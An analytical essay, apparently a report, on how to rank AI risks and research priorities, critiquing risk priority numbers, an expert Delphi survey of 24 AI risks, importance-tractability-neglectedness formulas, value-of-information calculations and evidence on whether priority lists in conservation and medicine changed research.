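The score is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings, each from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means that a failure is hard to catch before it reaches the customer. Quality Digest (2020) gives an example of two failures that both have an occurrence rating of 8. One can kill the customer, but inspectors nearly always catch it, so it scores 10 × 8 × 3 = 240. The other is a minor annoyance that inspectors hardly ever catch, and it scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240.

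Multiplying ratings like these makes little sense because they give only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On the older occurrence scale, a 10 meant that at least half of all items failed, and a 1 meant that no more than one in 1.5 million did. A failure could therefore become 750,000 times as common while its risk priority number rose only tenfold.

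In June 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, replaced the risk priority number in a joint handbook (AIAG, 2019). Scott Gray, who directs quality products at AIAG, explains in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019) that the number gave severity, occurrence and detection equal weight and could not distinguish between combinations of ratings that produced the same score. For example, 21 combinations produce a score of 80, with severity ratings ranging from 1 to 10.

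The handbook instead uses a table to assign each of the 1,000 possible combinations a high, medium or low "action priority". Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. Engineers had already partly corrected the old system by giving attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score.

The new table also produces odd results. In another example from Quality Digest, a worker has to position a metal part by hand before a machine drills it, and the ratings are 7, 8 and 8. A $25 electrical sensor that stops the drill when the part is out of place lowers the detection rating to 2. The old number would have dropped from 448 to 112, but the action priority remains high, even though the sensor eliminated the errors in the real factory behind the example. Quality Digest defends the result because the worker must still reposition parts. A high priority therefore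 shows that engineers should improve something, but it doesn't show that customers are in danger.

Multiplying severity by likelihood could repeat the older mistake of giving very different AI risks the same score. If a developer expects to catch nearly all misuse of a model that can help people build biological weapons, that model might score the same as one that writes routine emails.

### Asking 272 experts for probabilities

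For each AI risk in their 2026 survey, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic). They did not use a matrix or multiply ratings. An expert who expected substantial harm but also feared a catastrophe could put 60 points on substantial and 15 on catastrophic, which a single rating would not allow.

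The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantive publications on AI risk. They took part in a three-round Delphi study in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They gave one set of probabilities for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new precautions specific to AI, and another for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues described the second scenario briefly and acknowledged that experts may have imagined different policies.

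Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Experts in the area | Average severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
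| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Three are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

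Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They chose 10% only as a reference point, and small changes in the definitions could move some risks across it. But the first takeaway on the team's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, as if this were a measured property of the risks.

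### What the averages hide

The five average severities in the table differ by only 0.05, while the probabilities of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. This is because MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates each average by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting each number by its probability. Two very different risks can then have the same average, as in this invented example.

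| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 10% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 3.4 |
| Risk B | 0% | 5% | 55% | 35% | 5% | 3.4 |

The average treats every step between severity levels as equal, so the step from severe to catastrophic counts no more than the step from negligible to minor. If a typical severe harm costs $1 billion and a typical catastrophe costs $1 trillion, the step between them is a thousandfold increase in losses, and the expected loss is about $250 billion for risk A and $50 billion for risk B.

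Dangerous capabilities and false information are a real but less extreme example. Their averages are nearly identical, but experts considered dangerous capabilities about 1.7 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the true gap in expert opinion could be smaller. A foundation that mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should rank the risks by that probability rather than by the average.

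Experts also disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues report that the averages cluster near "substantial" but that individuals differed sharply in how many points they gave "catastrophic", especially for risks without historical precedents, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals. The mean doesn't show this disagreement either, since a 20% average could come from everyone saying 20%, or from a quarter saying 65% and the rest 5%. In the second case, finding out why the two groups disagree might be more useful than another survey.

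The order changed again on a separate question, which let all 272 experts pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% of experts would have picked each risk, so even the top risk got only about twice that. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th by average severity.

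One possible reason is that people picked from all the risks, including ones outside their field, and may have chosen whatever came easily to mind. Another is that the severity scale doesn't capture what worried them. One expert chose overreliance because it silently erodes people's judgement and is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on it. This kind of harm might do little damage by 2030 but a great deal later, so it would score low in a five-year survey even if the expert is right.

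### Eighteen chances of catastrophe

If 18 catastrophes each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

The survey doesn't imply that AI has an 85% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, a figure few people would accept. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the same as the chance of the most likely one. Different experts also rated different risks, so no one had to make all the estimates consistent with each other.

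The categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If competition had led the developer to release the system too early, experts could have counted the same case a third time.

This overlap matters to anyone who chooses projects from the top of a ranking down. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, shows that this method can miss the best set of projects when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Suppose two top-ranked projects each have a 50% chance of success, and both depend on future AI models working much as today's do. They will succeed or fail together, so the foundation has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Replacing one with a slightly less promising project that doesn't depend on that assumption would reduce that chance to about 25%.

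Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates than the survey. Saeri and colleagues cite figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. A 10% estimate is about 30 times the higher figure and 1,000 times the lower. However, the tournaments defined a catastrophe much more strictly, as 800 million deaths, while the survey counts one million deaths or a $100 billion loss with no deaths.

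Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the definitions. Who was surveyed probably matters too, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer such surveys. Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. That reason supports the ranking of the risks more than it supports the percentages.

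They also describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That allows for large disagreement, since 20% and 2% are an order of magnitude apart. The Metaculus question they cite is also about a different event, in which AI causes 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

### How much of the harm comes from AI?

Some experts thought AI had already caused a catastrophe by the survey's definition. One spread the $100 billion threshold over the five years, which gives $20 billion a year, and wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceed that amount. Another expert could have read the threshold as a single $100 billion disaster. The two could then give very different probabilities of catastrophe even if they agreed on how much money criminals will steal.

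It was also unclear whether to subtract the harm that would happen without AI. One expert raised this about a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The alternative is an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance may not cover. The expert asked whether to count all the deaths linked to the formula or only those beyond the number that would have happened without it.

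In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo similarly asked how much the probabilities across the whole survey would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, AI may not have increased the risks, and may only be associated with them because people are building it into almost everything.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030 is 21% with AI and 18% without it. An expert who imagines an attack in which the criminals use AI could reasonably answer 21%, while one who asks what AI adds would answer 3%. The survey results don't show which question each expert answered. This matters more to a foundation that funds only AI work than to a government protecting its power grid, because the government faces the full 21% either way.

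Experts who counted only losses would also put more points on the highest severity level than those who subtracted the gains. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would be catastrophic by the survey's definition, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

### Deaths, money and democracy on one scale

To compare 24 very different risks, Saeri and colleagues needed one scale for ten kinds of harm. They adapted it from existing frameworks and tested it on six experts. The table shows the scale's top three levels for four of the ten kinds of harm.

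| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

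Harms on the same row are not equally bad. A leak of two million people's details and an event that kills half a million people are both rated severe. The implied value of a life also varies between rows. It is $1 million at the bottom of the substantial level, where one death appears beside a $1 million loss, but only $100,000 at the bottom of the catastrophic level, where a million deaths appear beside a $100 billion loss. US regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would put a million deaths at over $10 trillion.

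Authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, is even harder to place. Saeri and colleagues suggest that it might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, which could change the ranking. Suppose the 18% for power centralization refers entirely to lock-in, and the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks refers to attacks that kill a million people. If lock-in is 100 times as bad as such an attack, power centralization is more than 80 times as important as weapons and cyberattacks, despite its lower percentage.

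The catastrophic level also has no upper limit. It includes both a million deaths and human extinction, which would kill about 8,000 times as many people. Rozell warns that a catch-all top category like this can hide the largest differences between risks. An expert who thinks AI might cause human extinction and one who thinks it might cause a very expensive cyberattack could give identical answers.

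The financial scale has a gap between its severe and catastrophic levels. The catastrophic level originally started at $10 billion, but pilot testers pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion without changing the severe level, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. One participant asked which level to choose for a loss of that size.

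Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale. That would help with gaps and inconsistent prices, but whether lasting tyranny is worse than a million deaths is a question of values, and agreement among AI specialists would not settle it for anyone else. A survey could instead ask for separate probabilities, such as the chance of a million deaths and the chance of lock-in, and each funder could apply its own weights. This would add many questions across 24 risks and two scenarios, so it might be practical only for the few highest-ranked risks.

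AI welfare fits the scale worst. The risk concerns AI systems that may be able to suffer, but none of the ten kinds of harm covers harm to AI. Experts were told to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it "where appropriate", which many found difficult. The survey's list of those who might be vulnerable included only people and organizations.

The experts' comments on AI welfare show that they answered different questions. One was almost certain that there is no such risk, but thought that if AI could suffer, its suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Another thought current systems very probably can't suffer and expected the harm to come from people making bad decisions because they believe otherwise. A low rating could therefore mean that AI is unlikely to suffer, that people are unlikely to be misled, or that the expert didn't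 know how to answer. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. The statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes AI welfare.

### How soon a ranking goes out of date

The experts gave their last answers in November 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. New evidence can make such estimates out of date. For example, a national cybersecurity agency might report that attacks by people using AI agents had risen sharply, but that the attacks were not new in kind and good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

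This news would probably not change the order much, because weapons and cyberattacks were already near the top, but it could change the percentages. More frequent attacks would be a reason to raise the estimate for business as usual. The estimate for pragmatic mitigations might rise by less, because the agency thinks ordinary precautions still work. A foundation that uses the ranking only to choose broad areas could keep using it for another year, but one deciding how much to spend on cyber defence needs newer estimates.

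When a risk changes, the organizers could re-survey only the experts who know it, which for weapons and cyberattacks means 84 people instead of 272. Repeating the whole survey every few months would exhaust the experts, who had to answer questions about responsibility and vulnerability as well as severity. The organizers could decide in advance what would trigger a new round, such as a doubling of reported attacks or a model passing a test that earlier ones failed. Risks that change more slowly, such as environmental harm from data centres, could wait for a full survey every year or two.

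The survey's percentages change with time, even without any news, because the period they cover ends in September 2030. If the 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks were spread evenly over the five years, it would fall to about 16% by December 2026, with three and three-quarter years left and no catastrophe yet. Quoting 21% for the time remaining would overstate the experts' estimate, and quoting it for the next five years would assume that nothing had changed since they answered.

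## Weighing tractability and the value of research

A foundation could not tell from a severity ranking, even an up-to-date one, where its money would help most. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts how much anyone could reduce each risk, or at what cost. They acknowledge that their ranking therefore reflects perceived danger rather than a comparison of costs and benefits, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on which precautions work.

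The survey's two scenarios are a poor substitute for a measure of tractability. Experts expected pragmatic precautions to lower the average severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, a range so narrow that it barely separates the 24 risks. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell further for some risks than for others, but the survey can't show whether tractability was the reason. MIT's website nevertheless presents some of the experts' comments as views on "the tractability of the most severe harms". One expert thought technical measures alone could hardly reverse the centralization of power, because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. Such comments are useful, but nobody could use them to rank the risks by tractability.

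### Why the largest risk may not come first

The US Environmental Protection Agency began comparing environmental risks in the 1980s to see whether its spending matched them. Hammitt argues in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* that ranking risks is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding how to spend money. The decision should depend on how much risk the next dollar removes, as in the earlier example of the chatbot's privacy filter.

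The loss from ignoring costs can be large. In *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, Cox (2012) simulated organizations choosing which risks to reduce. Those that ranked risks by simple formulas such as probability times impact sometimes achieved only 60% of the best possible reduction for their budget. Ranking by risk reduction per dollar achieved 98–100% at all but the smallest budgets. The simulated risks did not interact, which favours any kind of ranking. A funder of AI research would probably gain less from ranking by reduction per dollar, because it would have to guess both the costs and the reductions.

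Ranking risks by size is a reasonable shortcut if the largest risks are also the cheapest to reduce, and Hammitt points out that it takes much less information. But the ranking depends on how the risks are divided, and comparing actions avoids much of this problem. A foundation can compare a $1 million project to stop chatbots leaking email addresses with a $1 million project on voice-cloning scams, whether a catalogue lists privacy as one entry or eight.

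### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many donors, especially in the effective altruism movement, estimate the effect of an extra dollar by multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness. In its exact form, the calculation is

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

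The fractions are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Tractability is defined more narrowly here than elsewhere, as the effect of a percentage increase in resources rather than of a fixed sum. The table applies the formula to two problems, using invented figures.

| | AI-enabled fraud | Failures of AI agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per year | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Current spending on the problem | $500 million | $5 million |
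| Importance: harm prevented by solving 1% | $100 million | $20 million |
| Tractability: share solved with 1% more resources | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Neglectedness: increase from an extra $1 million | 0.2% | 20% |
| Harm prevented by an extra $1 million | $4 million | $40 million |

Agent teams cause a fifth as much harm as the other problem and are half as tractable, but an extra $1 million spent on them does ten times as much good because so few people work on them. This advantage shrinks as their funding grows. If harm and tractability stayed the same, the two problems would be equally good investments once spending on agent teams reached $50 million.

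One objection is that the method counts the same advantage twice. A neglected field still has easy work left, so people may rate it as tractable and then credit it again for being neglected. The exact formula avoids this by measuring tractability per percentage increase in resources, but rating each factor from 1 to 5 does not.

Critics also object to the precision of the result. If each of the six estimates behind the comparison is within a factor of three of the truth about two thirds of the time, and the errors are independent, agent teams would be the better investment only about 80% of the time. Defenders can reply that a foundation without a formula still makes the same guesses, but less openly. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't justify preferring one project to another because it scores 10% higher.

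The boundaries between problems also matter, because almost any problem looks neglected if someone defines it narrowly enough. If a funder splits a problem into ten equal parts, an extra dollar raises the funding for one part by ten times the percentage it would raise funding for the whole. But each part is only a tenth as important, so the estimated value of that dollar stays the same. The estimate goes wrong when the boundaries change partway through the calculation, for example if someone divides the importance of all loss-of-control risk by the money spent on one kind of test for it.

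Low spending can also be a warning that other funders examined a problem and found nothing worth paying for.

### When research is worth nothing

The formula treats research like any other spending, but a study that only finds out whether a harm will occur has no value unless the answer could change what people do. Suppose a risk is certain to cost $100 million, and a $30 million remedy would prevent it. People should buy the remedy with or without the study, so the study is worth nothing.

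Risk B has a 20% chance of costing 100, and the same remedy, which costs 30, would prevent it. Without research, the best choice is to do nothing and accept an expected cost of 20. Someone who knew whether the harm was coming would buy the remedy only in the 20% of cases that need it, at an expected cost of 6. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 14, even though B's expected harm is only a fifth of A's.

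The value of information depends on how close the decision is, as the table shows for other probabilities.

| Chance of the harm | Best choice without research | Expected cost without research | Expected cost with perfect knowledge | Value of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do nothing | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 20% | Do nothing | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 30% | Either | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 60% | Buy the remedy | 30 | 18 | 12 |
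| 100% | Buy the remedy | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study of risk B that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth 6.4, compared with 14 for one that is always right. A study that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even an alarming result would raise the chance of harm only to about 27%, and doing nothing would still lead to a smaller expected loss than the remedy.

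These sums cover research into whether a harm will happen, but research can also find a better remedy. A project that cut the price of the remedy from 30 to 10 would save 20 on risk A, even though everyone already knows about that risk. Engineering research on a well-understood risk can therefore be very valuable even when further measurement would add little.

To apply the method to an AI risk, a foundation would need rough figures for the chance and size of the harm, the price and effect of a remedy, and the reliability of the study. It would also have to judge whether the answer would arrive in time and whether anyone would act on it. A developer could estimate most of this for a chatbot that leaks email addresses. For the gradual loss of human agency, nobody knows what the remedy would be, let alone its price. Trying to apply the method is still useful there because it shows which figures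 are missing. A foundation might then look for remedies before paying for a better estimate of the danger.

Research is worth more if people can use the result repeatedly. Hammitt gives the example of cleaning up polluted sites with either a standard technology or a new one that might fail completely. If success at the first site shows that the new technology will work everywhere, it is worth trying first when

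chance of success > 1 / (1 + N × (1 − V) / V)

N is the number of sites and V is the share of the risk that the standard technology removes. If V is 80%, the new technology needs a better than 80% chance of success when there is one site, but less than a 29% chance when there are ten.

A new test for deception in AI models could be similarly valuable, since developers could use it on every later model. But Hammitt's example assumes that one success guarantees the rest, and a test that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. A foundation estimating the test's value should count only the models on which it expects the test to work.

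### Projects that overlap

A foundation could estimate the value of every project correctly and still choose badly, because the value of one project can depend on which others it funds. Cox argued in 2009 against funding from the top of a ranked list when projects have uncertain, correlated benefits, but this method can also choose badly when the benefits are certain and overlap. Suppose a foundation can afford two of three projects. X would remove 10 units of harm from leaks of personal data, Y would remove 9 of the same 10 units by another method, and Z would remove 5 units of harm from fraud. The ranking puts X and Y first, but together they would remove only 10 units, while X and Z would remove 15.

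Overlap like this seems likely in AI safety, where several teams may work on different ways to stop the same failure. A second method may still be worth having in case the first fails, but as a backup it is worth less than its score when rated alone.

Projects can also depend on one another. A test that detects dangerous abilities may prevent little harm if nobody has the authority to stop a release, and that authority may be of little use without a test. Each project would score badly if assessed alone, although doing both could be the best option on the list.

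In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) made a similar complaint about a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to set counterterrorism priorities. The formula leaves out what different combinations of actions would achieve for the money. Ezell, who defended the formula, had objected that their small invented examples did not prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right about the logic, but whether other methods work on problems of realistic size still matters to anyone choosing a replacement.

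A foundation can't compare every combination of projects, because there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 from 100. It can pick the best project, rescore the others on the assumption that the first will go ahead, and repeat. After choosing X, it would cut Y's score from 9 to 0 and choose Z. This method handles overlaps fairly well but can miss pairs of projects that work only together, so the staff would have to look for those separately.

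### Dividing a budget among three disasters

People find it hard to judge how separate risks combine. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans recruited online to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that chance, and tried to minimize the chance that any of the three would happen. The results cover 2,072 people who passed a check question, each of whom made six decisions drawn from a set of 120.

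The chance of surviving all three disasters is the product of the chances of avoiding each one, so the starting odds matter. Suppose those odds are 20%, 50% and 60%, and the full budget would add 40 percentage points to either of the first two or 30 points to the third. Someone who judged the projects separately would see no difference between the first two. But spending the full budget on the first would raise the chance of surviving all three disasters from 6% to 18%, while spending it on the second would raise it to only about 11%.

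| Allocation | Chance of avoiding all three disasters |
|---|---|
| No spending | 6.0% |
| Everything on the second | 10.8% |
| Equal shares | 14.8% |
| Everything on the first | 18.0% |
| $87.5 million on the first, $12.5 million on the second | 18.2% |

The last row shows the best possible allocation. Elga and colleagues prove that disasters should be ranked by the chance of surviving each one divided by how much the money would improve that chance, starting with the lowest ratio.

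Participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They gave more to disasters where spending was more effective, but not nearly enough extra to those they were least likely to survive. In a simple model of their choices, they gave the effectiveness of spending about 80% of the weight it needed, and gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight it needed.

People still did badly when Elga and colleagues changed the wording. One group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another group saw how many times larger the full budget would make the chance of avoiding each one, which nearly gives the answer. In that second group, 59% failed the check question, compared with about a third of the others.

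The researchers therefore suggest showing people complete allocations, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, much like the table above. They did not test this. The idea is sensible because the person choosing no longer has to do the multiplication, but somebody else must do it and decide which allocations to show.

The result is an imperfect guide to AI research budgets. The experiment included disasters that people had only a 1% chance of surviving, whereas the highest average chance of catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey was 21.5%. Even if the goal were to avoid every catastrophe, cutting a 21.5% risk by one percentage point would be worth only about a fifth more than cutting a 5% risk by the same amount. Unlike extinction, a catastrophe on the survey's scale would also leave survivors, so a second one would still matter.

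Smaller risks add up if people face them repeatedly. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of losing their whole bonus and any further earnings. At a constant 2.5%, a player who did nothing to reduce the risk would have only an 8% chance of lasting to the end.

The habit of spreading money evenly is the more relevant finding for a foundation, and it fits the earlier experiments on financial aid. But Elga and colleagues told participants that every dollar spent on a disaster would help as much as the one before, which they acknowledge is rarely true. If the first few grants in a field do most of the good, a more even division may be right.

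### Which research would experts fund?

One survey did ask AI researchers about tractability. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), listed 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

The experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with two statements about each research area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score for "promise". The table shows the five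 highest scores and two areas that experts considered important but hard to advance with that budget.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
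| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 5 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 | 41 |
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |

Controlling access to a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it, tied for third on importance but came 44th overall. A foundation with $10 million might reasonably decide not to fund this work, but a government with $500 million should fund it, because a low rating could mean that the work is too expensive for $10 million rather than hopeless. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point and recommend larger programmes for such areas.

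The exact order is unreliable because so few people rated each area. The top area's importance score comes from three people and its tractability score from four. If one of the three had answered 4 instead of 5, the area would have dropped to third place. Areas with so few ratings are also the most likely to reach the top by luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, and even the most widely rated area had only 16.

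Experts chose which research areas to rate, and many of those invited had written the papers that defined those areas. They may therefore have favoured their own work, and the survey's anonymity makes this impossible to check. This possible bias makes it less impressive that 52 of the 53 experts found at least one area both important and tractable.

The scale also doesn't capture how much harm an area would prevent. The question covers only a significant reduction in harms above a fixed threshold, so two areas could both score 5 for importance if experts were sure that one would prevent a few hundred deaths and the other a few million. The survey also had no separate score for neglectedness. Multiplying by such a score would count neglectedness twice if experts had already considered how much money a field has, as they should when judging what an extra $10 million would achieve.

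The ranking's broad pattern is more reliable than its exact order. Nine of the 15 leading areas concern testing, detection or monitoring, while theories of why deep learning works came near the bottom. All the areas on interactions between AI agents reached the top 30, although risk catalogues seldom list dangers from such interactions. But the pattern partly reflects the question, because a two-year deadline and a requirement for measurable progress favour tests over theory.

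### How the order differs from a ranking by severity

Some of the most severe risks involve the same subjects as the most promising research areas. The table matches the five most severe risks in the study by Saeri and colleagues with the closest of the 15 leading research areas.

| Risk | Closest leading research areas, with rank |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Forecasting new abilities (1), testing for deception (3), finding hidden abilities (6) |
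| Competitive dynamics | None |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Testing for help with weapons (2), testing hacking abilities (5), measuring cyber threats (9) |
| Power centralization | None |
| False information | None directly |

The agreement on weapons and dangerous capabilities is encouraging because different questions led to similar topics. But it may partly reflect experts' shared concerns. Testing for a danger also doesn't reduce it unless someone acts on the results.

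The blanks for competition and power centralization don't measure tractability, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out research on policy and governance. Nobody could rate work on how to slow a race between developers or share the profits from AI. A foundation that took its risks from one list and its projects from the other would find plenty to fund on cyberattacks and nothing on competition, although experts gave the two the same average severity. To compare them fairly, the foundation would have to ask the same questions about governance research, preferably at several budgets, and include people who know how laws and institutions change.

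## What lists have done to research agendas and public attention

A ranking of research areas affects research only if researchers or funders act on it. It is hard to tell whether they do, because people tend to list topics that already interest them. Suppose researchers publish 40 papers a year on a topic before it appears on a priority list and 80 a year afterwards, while papers on a similar topic that narrowly missed the list rise from 40 to 70 a year over the same period. Most of the growth in the listed topic would probably have happened anyway, and the list could account for about 10 papers a year.

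The main follow-up studies of priority lists in conservation and medicine don't make this comparison, so they are better evidence of what happened after a list appeared than of what the list caused.

### A hundred questions about conservation

In 2008, a group of conservation scientists and practitioners chose 100 questions whose answers would do most to protect the world's wildlife. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) had 222 people who work in conservation each score ten of the questions, chosen at random, for relevance. To measure research effort, they counted review articles published since 2009 and estimated an average of 53 per question.

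The more relevant questions had received somewhat more research, but the correlation was only 0.29, so relevance accounted for about 8% of the variation in effort. Jucker and colleagues classed 21 of the 100 questions as knowledge gaps because they were in the upper half for relevance and the lower half for effort. If relevance and effort had been unrelated, about 25 questions would have met that definition.

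The study could not measure the list's effect because all 100 questions were on the list, so there was nothing to compare them with. The correlation would have been the same if the list had doubled the research on every question, so this seemingly poor result doesn't show that the list had little effect.

Citations are closer to direct evidence. By July 2016, 229 publications had cited the list, 70 of them specifically to justify research on one of its topics. Some of these researchers may have chosen their topic because of the list, while others may have chosen it first and looked for support afterwards.

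Respondents also gave higher relevance scores to the topics they knew best. Questions about new technology were the least familiar and scored unusually low for relevance. Jucker and colleagues could not tell whether researchers work hardest on the most pressing problems or consider a problem pressing because many people have already studied it. Surveys of AI experts may have the same difficulty. Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only the risks they knew about, which could raise the scores of well-studied risks.

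### From patients' priorities to funded studies

The James Lind Alliance, a British organization, helps patients, carers and clinicians choose research priorities for a health condition. Each of its partnerships collects unanswered questions through a survey, sorts them into a list of 40 to 70, cuts the list to 20 or 30 with a second survey, and agrees on a Top 10 at a workshop.

*Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared the treatments prioritised by the Alliance's partnerships with those in trials registered between 2003 and 2012, and found "an important mismatch". It also describes an earlier study of knee arthritis, in which patients and clinicians wanted more research on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping, while the vast majority of published studies tested drugs. However, the first partnership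 published its priorities only in 2010, so researchers had registered many of the trials before there was a list to follow. The mismatch is therefore a good reason to make such lists, but it provides little evidence of whether they work.

Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, interviewed 20 people with knowledge of 25 partnerships. They knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 topics had received funding, although more than 100 partnerships had used the method by then. Researchers tended to cite a Top 10 to strengthen the case for studies they had already planned. No interviewee reported that a researcher had changed plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it was missing from the list.

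This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only three of the 20 interviewees were researchers who had worked with a list without helping to write it. Some interviewees also said that a Top 10 gave researchers the confidence to keep applying for a grant. A list could therefore keep researchers from abandoning a study, even if it never gave anyone a new idea.

The effect on funders is easier to see. After a partnership on childhood disability made continence problems a priority, Britain's National Institute for Health Research asked for proposals on them. It wanted a survey of current practice in the health service. Parents working with one group of applicants pointed out that this would miss what families did for themselves, so the applicants added that to their proposal. They won the grant, and two of the parents became co-investigators.

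Other priorities led to little or no research. Seven years after patients and clinicians agreed on priorities for Lyme disease, whose chronic form is medically disputed, nobody in Britain had done research on any of them. Some funders called for proposals on Top 10 topics but received few because researchers lacked the skills or interest. One funder consulted nobody from the partnership and worded its call so badly that no one could write a proposal to fit it.

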